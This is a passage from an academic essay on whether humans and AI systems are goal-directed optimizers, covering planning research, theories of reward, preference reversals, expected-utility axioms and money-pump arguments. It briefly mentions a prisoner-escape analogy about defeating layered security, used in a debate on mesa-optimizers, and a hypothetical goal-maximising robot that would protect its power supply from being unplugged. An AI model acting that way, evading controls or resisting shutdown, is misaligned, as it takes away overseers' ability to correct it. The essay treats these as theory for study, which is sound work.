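Besides planning or relying on stored values, an agent can store predictions. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) studied the *successor representation*, a table of which situations tend to follow from each starting point. To value an act, the agent multiplies these predictions by the current values of the situations and adds up the results. This takes less computation than planning because the agent does not have to think through the steps that lead to each situation.

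Suppose the woman on her way to the interview has stored only how often each option gets her there on time, 70 per cent for the bus and 95 per cent for the taxi. If the job suddenly matters twice as much, she multiplies by the new value and takes the taxi at once. But if she hears of roadworks on one street along the bus route, she doesn't change the 70 per cent until she has been late a few times. If she had planned the route street by street, she would have changed it immediately. Momennejad and colleagues report a similar pattern in two experiments, in which people adapted better to changes in reward than to changes in the order of events.

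Stored predictions complicate the evidence for search because an animal or a person can use them to pass a devaluation test. In the two-step task, a player who had stored "A usually leads to pink" would also switch to B after a rare win, since the 70 and 30 per cent probabilities never change. Both tests distinguish agents that use predicted outcomes from agents that don't, but they are much worse at distinguishing agents that think ahead when they choose from agents that look up an earlier prediction.

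People may also plan earlier and then act out of habit. Daw and colleagues found that a signal in the striatum, which researchers had linked with model-free learning, reflected values from planning as well as from model-free learning. They suggest that the planning system might train the habit system, which would then produce the same choices without further planning. In that case, a choice a person makes today without thinking could result from a comparison they made last month.

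### Cutting the search down

Two first moves and two screens are easy to compare, but the number of sequences grows quickly in longer problems. With two options at each step, there are 8 sequences of three steps, 256 of eight steps and more than a million of twenty. Nobody goes through them all, so people who do plan must leave most of them out.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found that people evaluating sequences of gains and losses stopped considering a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss. If one of two first moves brings such a loss, this *pruning* reduces the number of eight-step sequences to evaluate from 256 to 128. However, it also makes people miss any sequence in which an early loss leads to something better. People kept pruning even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive, so Huys and colleagues describe it as a Pavlovian reflex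 triggered by the loss.

Pruning limits which strategies a person considers, so it differs from an ordinary dislike of losses. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 200, and another gains 10 twice. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains values the first route at −140 + 200 = 60 and still prefers it to the second, at 20. Someone who prunes stops at the loss of 70 and never considers the gain of 200, so they can choose the worse route by their own criterion. Huys and colleagues report that pruning occurred in addition to loss aversion.

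People can also simplify the problem before they start. In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan with a mental map that includes only the details worth attending to. In their maze experiments, people were more aware of the obstacles that mattered to the route than of others. In the same year, Frederick Callaway and colleagues recorded the steps of people's planning by having them click on locations to reveal the reward at each one before choosing a path. They compared the clicks with a strategy that weighs the benefit of looking further against its cost, and found that people searched fairly efficiently. However, clicking is slower and more deliberate than thinking, so people may search less carefully in their heads.

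People can learn to search deeper with practice. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who became better at a four-in-a-row variant of noughts and crosses planned further ahead. They inferred the depth by fitting a search algorithm to the players' moves, so the finding depends on that algorithm being roughly right. It still counts against the idea, which the experiments on overtrained rats might suggest, that practice only replaces planning with habit.

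How much people plan also depends on what they stand to gain. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude that people learn to adjust the balance between planning and stored values to the demands of the environment. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) reports that people make fewer model-based choices when deciding for someone else, and that the size of this reduction depends on how prosocial they are.

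The 2026 experiment used a version of the task that needs no rare transitions. Two pairs of spaceships lead to the same two planets. Suppose a player takes the orange ship to the purple planet and earns 5 points. The player then has to choose from the other pair, and takes the green ship to the red planet and earns 8. When the first pair comes back, a planner takes the cyan ship, because it also goes to the red planet. A model-free player takes the orange ship again, because flying the green ship taught it nothing about the cyan one.

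### Are people optimizers?

These experiments bear on a dispute about how to define an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimizer only if it runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. It treats humans as the standard example of a *mesa-optimizer*, an optimizer produced by another optimizer (here, evolution). Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that humans clearly don't fit the paper's definition of an optimizer.

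Barnett thinks the brain considers at most three or four alternatives during everyday activities such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and working, and that the rules of thumb that suggest these alternatives largely determine the choice. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. Describing people as optimizers may predict their behavior well, but he expects better descriptions once we know how the brain makes decisions.

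His analogy is a neural network trained to collect keys in a maze. The network could just follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it, even though an observer might think it searches for the plan that yields the most keys.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in the discussion under Barnett's post that if the term doesn't even describe humans, it can't be the right way to understand how trained systems come to pursue the wrong ends. He was more concerned about systems that can sensibly be called goal-directed, whether or not they contain an explicit search.

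Others in the discussion replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when they are trying to get out of debt. Barnett granted that someone who listed everything she could do, wrote down the costs and chose the cheapest option would be searching explicitly, but he claims that very little human behaviour is like this.

One commenter replied that an hour of search a day can determine what happens to a person, and gave the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time, Carol has about one chance in 100,000 of finding them all open. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail together, so the guards should treat him like Alice.

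The experiments support Barnett's claim that people seldom search when nobody has explained a situation to them. After 900 rounds of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' game, 57 of 67 volunteers showed no significant sign of using a model to choose, although those who relied more on one tended to earn more. But Barnett's point that people consider few alternatives doesn't count against their being optimizers, because the definition sets no minimum and someone who compares three plans is searching. People's pruning and simplified maps would also make little sense if they never searched.

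Those who think humans are optimizers can also point out that people pursue the same end by different means in different situations. A person in debt may spend less, take a second job or ask a brother for a loan. This is weaker evidence than deliberate planning, because Barnett's network would also reach keys in many mazes it had never seen. A better example is a person who has no rule of thumb for a problem and has to imagine several attempts before making one.

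None of these experiments settles whether the objective is explicitly represented. The experimenters supplied the criterion, usually money, and the fitted algorithms assume a number for each result. A good fit shows that people's choices follow such numbers, but not that a separate state in the brain stores them. Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective, and he predicts that extracting a consistent one from a human brain will be very difficult. A commenter asked why an objective encoded in the connections between neurons shouldn't count. If it does count, people are optimizers at least while planning. On Barnett's reading, they would also need a criterion consistent enough to write down.

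## Where do people's criteria come from, and are they stable?

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter supplies the criterion, so an account of choosing by outcomes must also explain why people rank some outcomes above others. Saying that they prefer what they find rewarding is circular if reward is defined as whatever an animal seeks, as it often is in theories of learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid this circularity by defining reward by what an outcome does for the body.

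### Reward as relief from a need

Their model gives each regulated bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, a *set point*, which is the ideal level for the animal. *Drive* is the distance between the body's current state and its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and the sum runs over all the quantities. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

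r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive of a rat that lacks only food is the square of its shortfall. A rat that is 4 units short has a drive of 16, and one unit of food reduces this to 9, so the reward is 7. The same unit is worth 3 to a rat that is 2 units short, and −1 to a rat that is already at its set point. If the first rat is also 3 units short of water, the food is worth only about 5.6, because drive falls from √(4⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 18.4 to √(3⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 12.7. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hungrier rats worked harder for food, and others in which one need reduced an animal's interest in satisfying another.

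The rat in this model is also cautious. One unit of food is worth 7 to the rat that is 4 units short, and two units are worth 12. An even chance of two units or nothing is therefore worth 6 on average, so the rat prefers one unit for certain.

An animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. If γ is the discount on later reward, D₀ is the starting drive and the animal ends up at its set points, the rewards along the way add up to

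total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Since D₀ is fixed, the path with the most reward is also the path with the least drive. With γ at 0.9, the rat with a drive of 16 gets a reward of 16 if it eats its fill at once. If it first lets its shortfall grow to 5, it gets 16 − 25 = −9 and then 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, for a total of 13.5. Without discounting, both paths would total 16 and the rat would have no reason to eat sooner. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

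However, an animal can't wait for its food to be digested before it learns from eating. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates K from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories.

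The estimate can also lead an animal to eat too much. If each unit of a very tasty food brings a bonus of 4 on top of the fall in drive, the first unit past the set point is worth −1 + 4 = 3, the second is worth −3 + 4 = 1, and the third is worth −5 + 4 = −1. The animal therefore stops two units above its set point. Its criterion depends on its body's needs but can still favor eating more than the body needs.

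Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and that rewards such as company and novelty remain a challenge for it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin are more hopeful in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and thirst, also track an animal's social state, and they mention a proposal that people set themselves financial targets that work as set points. The case for social needs is stronger, because researchers can look for the circuit without watching what the animal seeks. If the only evidence for a financial set point is that somebody saves until she has $10,000, the definition of reward is circular again.

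### Learning what an outcome is worth

Hunger may not affect what a rat does to get food. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods. He then made some of them hungry and let them all press the lever, which no longer delivered food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did change how much they pressed to match its new value.

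Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. It explains why a change in hunger or thirst may not change a rat's pressing, as the second section mentioned. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that incentive learning also occurs with warmth, sex and changes in value caused by drugs. Even the connection between hunger and food seems to require some learning. Rats deprived of food for the first time ate less than they needed, and hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before.

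Balleine's result is hard to reconcile with the simplest way of turning Keramati and Gutkin's model into a planner. A rat that predicted a pellet and worked out on the spot how much the pellet would reduce its drive should have pressed more as soon as it was hungry, but Balleine's rats did so only after they had eaten the food while hungry. Storing a value for each act in each bodily state doesn't explain this either, because the rats weren't pressing the lever when they ate the food and so learned nothing about pressing. They must have learned what the food was worth when they were hungry and combined this with their knowledge that pressing produces it.

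Burton and Balleine add that habits respond directly to changes in hunger. A rat that presses a lever harder as soon as it gets hungry may therefore be acting from habit. If it were pressing to get the food, it would first have to learn that the food had become more valuable.

Experience can also fix a preference in place. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, imagines someone who picks both apples and oranges. If she has good luck with oranges, she picks them more often, gets better at choosing ripe ones and comes to like them more. If her first few apples are bad, she may avoid apples for good and never discover that those were unusual. Two people with the same needs and inborn tastes could end up with opposite rankings of the two fruits.

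### What selection favoured and what people want

Natural selection explains why many of these needs exist. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, psychologists and biologists commonly assume that some outcomes are inherently good or bad for an animal's survival, and that evolution has given the animal a tendency to approach the good ones and avoid the bad ones. For example, meat attracts carnivores, grass attracts herbivores, and pain repels both.

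A trait spreads if it leads to more surviving descendants, whatever its owner cares about. Wanting food, sex, company and status had this effect often enough among our ancestors that people now want those things for their own sake, and don't generally rank their options by how many descendants each would produce.

A couple who use contraception know how sex leads to children and use that knowledge to avoid having any. Their predictions are accurate, so their criterion must explain the choice. A rat that drinks saccharin may be misled by the taste, but someone who puts sweetener in her coffee because it has no calories is not. She wants the sweetness without the energy that originally made a liking for sweetness useful.

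Natural selection neither ranks nor predicts outcomes, so it has no goal or criterion that people could fail to meet. Safron describes preferences as selective pressures and vice versa. This lets him treat genes, brains and cultures in a single theory, but the shared vocabulary makes it easy to forget that a person can knowingly prefer an outcome that selection works against.

Natural selection did not favour bodily stability for its own sake either. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. No set point for food or temperature could explain the criterion such a parent acts on.

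### Goals that people make up

Some goals have no obvious connection to survival or reproduction. Gareth Wild, for example, set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions him, and tries to describe invented goals precisely enough for a computer to keep score.

Davidson and colleagues put people in a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short programs, each of which takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. You couldn't tell whether somebody had succeeded by looking at the room afterwards, because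 the block could have got onto the desk in other ways. The criterion has to apply to the whole course of events, as it does for Wild's goal.

People built these games largely from common parts. Ignoring the particular objects involved, Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the games' programs. The five most common, which cover things like holding a ball and the ball ending up in a bin, made up 47.5 per cent of all uses. Half of the 126 structures appeared only once. If people can combine familiar parts in new ways, they can adopt far more goals than evolution or past reward could have given them one by one.

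Davidson and colleagues also wrote a program that invents games. It learned to distinguish the human games from scrambled versions, then searched for new games that scored well by the same standard. A hundred people rated a mixture of human and generated games without knowing which were which. Their ratings showed no significant difference between human games and generated games of the same general type. Generated games of types that no participant had thought of scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human-likeness.

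None of this shows that people store goals as programs. The participants had to invent games with scores, so the collection included only goals that could be scored. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school". They also paid participants $10, plus $2 if the game met the rules. A participant trying to get a ball into a bin probably had the money in mind as well, and could drop the game's criterion as soon as the session ended.

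*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even a foolish or unachievable goal is useful because it gives structure to thinking. Testing ideas and plans against a goal can lead someone to ideas that go beyond what she already knew, and other people can then use those ideas without sharing the goal. This may explain why people are able to invent goals, but it doesn't follow that they pursue them for this reason, and Wild, for example, presumably wanted to park in all the spaces for its own sake.

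### Rankings that depend on the question

A person who can adopt a new criterion in an afternoon might still have a stable ranking of what she cares about most. But experiments on simple gambles suggest that even a person's ranking of two bets can depend on how the experimenter asks for it.

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

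| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

When people chose between a safe bet and a long shot, they often took the safe bet. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often asked more for the long shot. In fact, 127 of the 173 participants asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Someone who asks $5 for the long shot and $4 for the safe bet seems to value the long shot more, yet she chooses the safe bet.

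The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had produced the effect, and in 1979 they tried to eliminate it but failed. People who had chosen the safe bet still asked a higher price for the long shot 56 per cent of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70 per cent of the time when they played for real money.

This probably happens because being asked for a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money. They start from the $16 and don't lower their price enough to account for the two-thirds chance of losing. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. If so, many people may have a fairly steady preference between the bets and be bad at expressing it in dollars. But selling a bet for a price is also a choice, and the price determines what the person ends up with.

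What people will pay for a product can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with it. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The number hardly affected which product they valued more, since nearly all of them would pay more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The size of the effect on what people will pay is uncertain, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker anchoring in similar experiments in 2012.

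Plott eventually replied that people have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. In his view, first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and choices settle down with experience and feedback. In 1996, James Cox and Grether found that the usual pattern of reversals largely disappeared when people priced the bets in an auction repeated five times. But Lichtenstein and Slovic had found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who had plenty of experience with bets, though probably not with pricing them.

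Even if prices settle, people may not have discovered anything about themselves. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tend to move towards the prices that people have just seen, so bidders who had seen other prices might have settled on other values. Incentive learning raises a similar doubt. Until a rat has eaten a food while hungry, nothing in its behaviour suggests that the food already has a value for it in that state. Experience seems to create the value, and it may also create some of the preferences that people settle on.

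### One value or several?

If people had a single scale of value, neuroscientists might be able to find it in the brain. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey, and the experimenters can put every offer on a single scale. They found cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, whose firing varied with value on this scale. For some of these cells, it varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, so they fired about equally for one drop of grape and three of apple. The firing did not depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

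In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that such findings do not establish that the brain calculates values. A better offer also attracts more attention and makes the animal more likely to act, so a cell that responds to attention or to readiness to act will seem to track value. An animal also does not need values to choose well. It can adjust its policy directly, by becoming more likely to repeat an act that turned out well, or it can compare two options one feature at a time. An experimenter could still summarise its choices with a scale on which one drop of grape equals three of apple, even if nothing in its brain represented that ratio.

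Direct adjustment of a policy can't be the whole explanation. Like Q-learning, it has difficulty accounting for devaluation and incentive learning, in which animals change an act after learning something new about its outcome. Something in the brain must keep track of what a particular food is now worth. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* links this updating in mice to the orbitofrontal cortex, the region where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded. But an animal could keep a separate record of each outcome's value without converting them all to a common scale.

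An older theory, proposed by the psychologist Clark Hull in the 1940s, held that hunger, thirst and other needs all feed into one general drive. Burton and Balleine report that early experiments partly supported him. Rats that had learned a behavior while hungry kept doing it when they were thirsty instead, and adding a second need could make them respond more. But both effects broke down beyond a certain point. Burton and Balleine think that separate motivational states, which can inhibit one another, fit the evidence better.

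Yoshida and colleagues describe a model by Zack Dulberg and others in which an artificial agent has a separate learner for each need, and the learners compete to choose its next action. This arrangement was more efficient in complex environments. Such an agent has several criteria, and which matters most depends on its state.

### Values tied to situations

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner apply a similar idea to everything people care about in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They suggest that a person's values are many learned tendencies, each of which developed because it led to reward in certain situations and is most active in similar ones. For example, when a baby happens to get juice in its mouth, it tastes sugar, and its brain reinforces whatever it was just doing. At first the baby only learns to grab a juice pouch in front of its face. As it understands its surroundings better,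 the same tendency makes it turn around for a pouch it remembers seeing. By then it wants juice, an object in the world, rather than the reward signal that reinforced the tendency.

Pope and Turner thus distinguish what the brain rewards from what the person wants. If the baby had grown up with chocolate instead, it would have learned to like chocolate. And an adult may refuse direct stimulation of her reward circuits, even if she knows it would produce more reward than anything else she could do, because it wouldn't benefit anything she has learned to care about.

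Unlike a habit, one of these tendencies can favour an outcome and use planning to reach it. When several are active at once, Pope and Turner expect something like a bargain between them. The woman on her way to the interview may care about her career, her savings and her health, but she thinks mostly of her career when she sees the time and of her savings when she sees the taxi's meter.

The theory fits preference reversals fairly well, since pricing a bet and choosing between two bets are different situations and could activate different tendencies. It also explains how people can want so many unrelated things. But it is largely a conjecture about how the brain learns, and it risks fitting any behavior, because one can always propose another tendency after seeing what somebody did. To test it, researchers would have to predict from a person's history which situations will change her choices.

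People who devote themselves to a single distant goal are harder to explain this way. An athlete may train ten years for one competition, and some people care about abstract things that have never rewarded them, such as the welfare of people who will live centuries from now. A defender of the explanation can reply that praise or a sense of belonging may have taught them to care about these goals. Even so, once a person has such a goal, it guides her choices in situations very unlike those where she acquired it.

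### How much stability a criterion needs

Choosing by expected outcomes requires an agent to rank the options it is considering. The agent doesn't have to rank every possible outcome or keep the same ranking for life. The woman can decide between the bus and the taxi without knowing whether she would rather be a good cellist or live by the sea. Even if she cares less about punctuality once she has the job, she still had a goal on the morning of the interview. The theorems about consistent choice, discussed in the next section, require considerably more.

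But a criterion that changed from minute to minute would be useless to her. She pays for the taxi now to be on time in half an hour, so her choice makes sense only if she will still want to be on time when she arrives. The longer a plan takes, the longer she must keep wanting its outcome. If punctuality was worth 200 to her when she called the taxi but an unrelated amount by the next corner, knowing the first figure wouldn't help an observer predict whether she will stay in the car.

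A criterion can be this stable even if it depends on circumstances, as long as it depends on them in a regular way. A rat's desire for food rises and falls several times a day, but someone who knows when it last ate, and whether it has eaten the food on offer while hungry before, can predict its choices fairly well. Ariely's students are predictable in a more limited way. You could guess that a student would prefer the keyboard to the trackball, but to guess how much she would pay for the keyboard, you might need to know the last two digits of her social security number.

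## Does consistent choice show that an agent has a goal?

The woman on her way to the interview only has to rank a few trips and keep to that ranking for half an hour. Decision theorists usually study an agent that can rank any two options, including gambles, without contradicting itself. As mentioned in the first section, such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

This seems to offer a way to find an agent's goal without looking inside the agent. An observer would check that the agent's choices are consistent, calculate the utility function that fits them, and call that function the goal. Some AI researchers have also argued that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have such a function, because inconsistent choices would leave it worse off.

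### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z, and the probabilities used to mix lotteries, such as p, lie strictly between 0 and 1.

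| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Its preferences form a ranking. |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p | Mixing the same chance of Z into both lotteries doesn't change which one it prefers. |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q | Nothing is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. |

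An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) × u(o)

Any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, and this is easy to check. Proving the converse requires constructing the utility function from the agent's preferences. The utility of an outcome between the best and the worst possible outcomes is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The axioms guarantee that such a p exists.

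Suppose the woman can take only the bus or the taxi. With the values and costs from the first section, her best outcome is to arrive on time by bus (98) and her worst is to arrive late by taxi (−30). She should then be indifferent between arriving on time by taxi and a gamble with a 78 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 22 per cent chance of the worst. She should also be indifferent between arriving late by bus and a gamble with a 22 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 78 per cent chance of the worst. By independence, she can replace each outcome of a trip with its equivalent gamble without changing her preferences. Taking the bus is then equivalent to a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.77 chance of the best outcome, and taking the taxi to a 0.95 × 0.78 ≈ 0.74 chance. She prefers the higher chance, so she takes the bus, as she did in the original table.

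Her utilities now run from 0 to 1 instead of from −30 to 98, but they rank every gamble the same way. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes a choice. A utility of 0.78 therefore only places arriving on time by taxi between two other outcomes, and doesn't measure how strongly she wants it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that, with a richer set of axioms, an observer can also infer the probabilities from choices. Suppose an experimenter lets the woman choose between winning $100 if the bus is on time and winning $100 if a ticket drawn at random from a hundred is numbered 60 or lower. If she bets on the bus, the experimenter raises the 60 until she doesn't mind which bet she gets. If this happens at 70, her probability that the bus will be on time is 0.7.

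The method works only if $100 is worth the same to her whether or not the bus is on time. If she needs the money more after missing the interview, she may prefer to bet that the bus will be late even if she doesn't think that's likely. Savage's axioms include an assumption that rules this out.

### Money pumps

Defenders of the axioms often argue that an agent who violates them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a man in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs him only $500 each time. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

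He holds contract A. The dean hints that he could have C instead for $20, and he pays. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his first contract back but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

The man loses money only if he prefers each new contract by more than $20, his preferences stay the same throughout, and he considers each offer as if it were the last. If he knows that all three offers are coming, he can reason backwards. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 less. He prefers C to that, so he pays $20 once for C, the assistant professorship, and turns down the second swap.

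Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The dean first asks for $20 to settle on contract A at once. If the man refuses, the dean will offer him B for A, and then, if he refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the meeting. The man knows he would accept C at the last step, so at the second step he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step, he is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays $20 to keep the contract he already had.

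This version still assumes that the man considers only what can still happen when he chooses at each step. If he could decide beforehand to refuse everything and stick to that decision, he would keep A without paying. Gustafsson argues that this solution has its own problems.

The man could also object that "A minus $20, when I could have kept A for nothing" is a different outcome from "A minus $20", and that he likes it less than B. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them, and that rationality requires indifference here. This reply depends on a view about what people may reasonably care about, and the four axioms don't contain such a view.

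Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, so it is enough for him that such a dean could exist. He says he isn't arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone predicting what an AI system will do, however, has to ask how often it will meet such a dean.

### Options that nobody can rank

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticises how AI researchers have used these results. They have often claimed that there is a theorem showing that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found no such result among them.

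Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments concern preferences, but their conclusions depend on assumptions like those in the dean's case, so they aren't theorems.

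Thornley thinks completeness is especially hard to defend. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it, as it would with two identical piles of banknotes. If she still has no preference when someone adds a dollar to the egg, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

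A trader might try to exploit this by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may take the album, but she then refuses the egg alone, because it is worse than the egg and dollar she gave up. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never requires her to act against a preference, and it protects her from every money pump for completeness.

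The policy makes her choices depend on the past, which Gustafsson's argument doesn't allow. But she loses nothing by following it, and a capable AI system could follow it too. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the problem affects them as well. His argument about the dean doesn't assume completeness, so strict cycles remain hard to defend. The woman clearly wants both the egg and the album, so an agent can have goals even if no utility function represents its preferences.

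### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimisation would remove any inconsistency that leaves an agent worse off and that humans could notice, so we should expect advanced agents to look coherent to us. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this kind of argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales rejects three claims that would together make advanced AI predictable: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it.

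The continuity axiom is a problem for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. Even Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and still pay a penny if the chance were one in a trillion. These payments may be strange, but they aren't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a slightly safer prospect in return.

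Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation depends on the losses they incur. Developers will notice and fix a trading program that loses money every day by trading in a circle. But if the program's preferences form a cycle among three things that nobody ever offers it in the order needed to exploit it, it loses nothing and nobody has a reason to change it. Checking a huge number of preferences for consistency also takes computation, which may cost more than an occasional bad trade.

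Grace (2021) argues more modestly, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that these arguments describe an incentive. An agent whose choices go in circles gets less of what it wants, so the agent itself, its makers and its competitors all put pressure on it to become more consistent. This is plausible for an agent that already wants something, but an agent that wants nothing has no reason to become more consistent, and consistency alone wouldn't give it a goal.

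### A utility function for every policy

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. Others had published the construction before him, and it takes only a few lines. Let a history h be everything the agent observes and does, in order. For a policy π that picks one act in each situation, define

U(h) = 1 if every act in h is the one that π picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

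An agent that follows π can only produce histories with a utility of 1, whatever its surroundings do. Its expected utility is therefore

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h) = Σ P(h | π) × 1 = 1

Since U is never greater than 1, no other policy can score higher than π. If π sometimes picks at random, we can give a utility of 1 to every history whose acts π might have picked. Then π still scores 1, though other policies may too.

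Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and its utility function gives 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. Its expected utility is 1. If it instead tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to twitch or keep still, its expected utility would be 1/4 over two steps and about 1/1,000 over ten. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot through trades, because it never trades. But if someone reaches for its plug, it just twitches, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its power supply.

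By the same construction, the neighbour who always takes the bus counts as a perfect maximiser, with a utility of 1 for every history in which he takes the bus. Having a utility function therefore doesn't distinguish him from the woman, who compares her options. Shah thinks the reason to expect advanced AI systems to have goals has to come from somewhere other than the theorems, such as facts about what people want to build. He doesn't claim that these systems will lack goals.

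### What counts as an outcome

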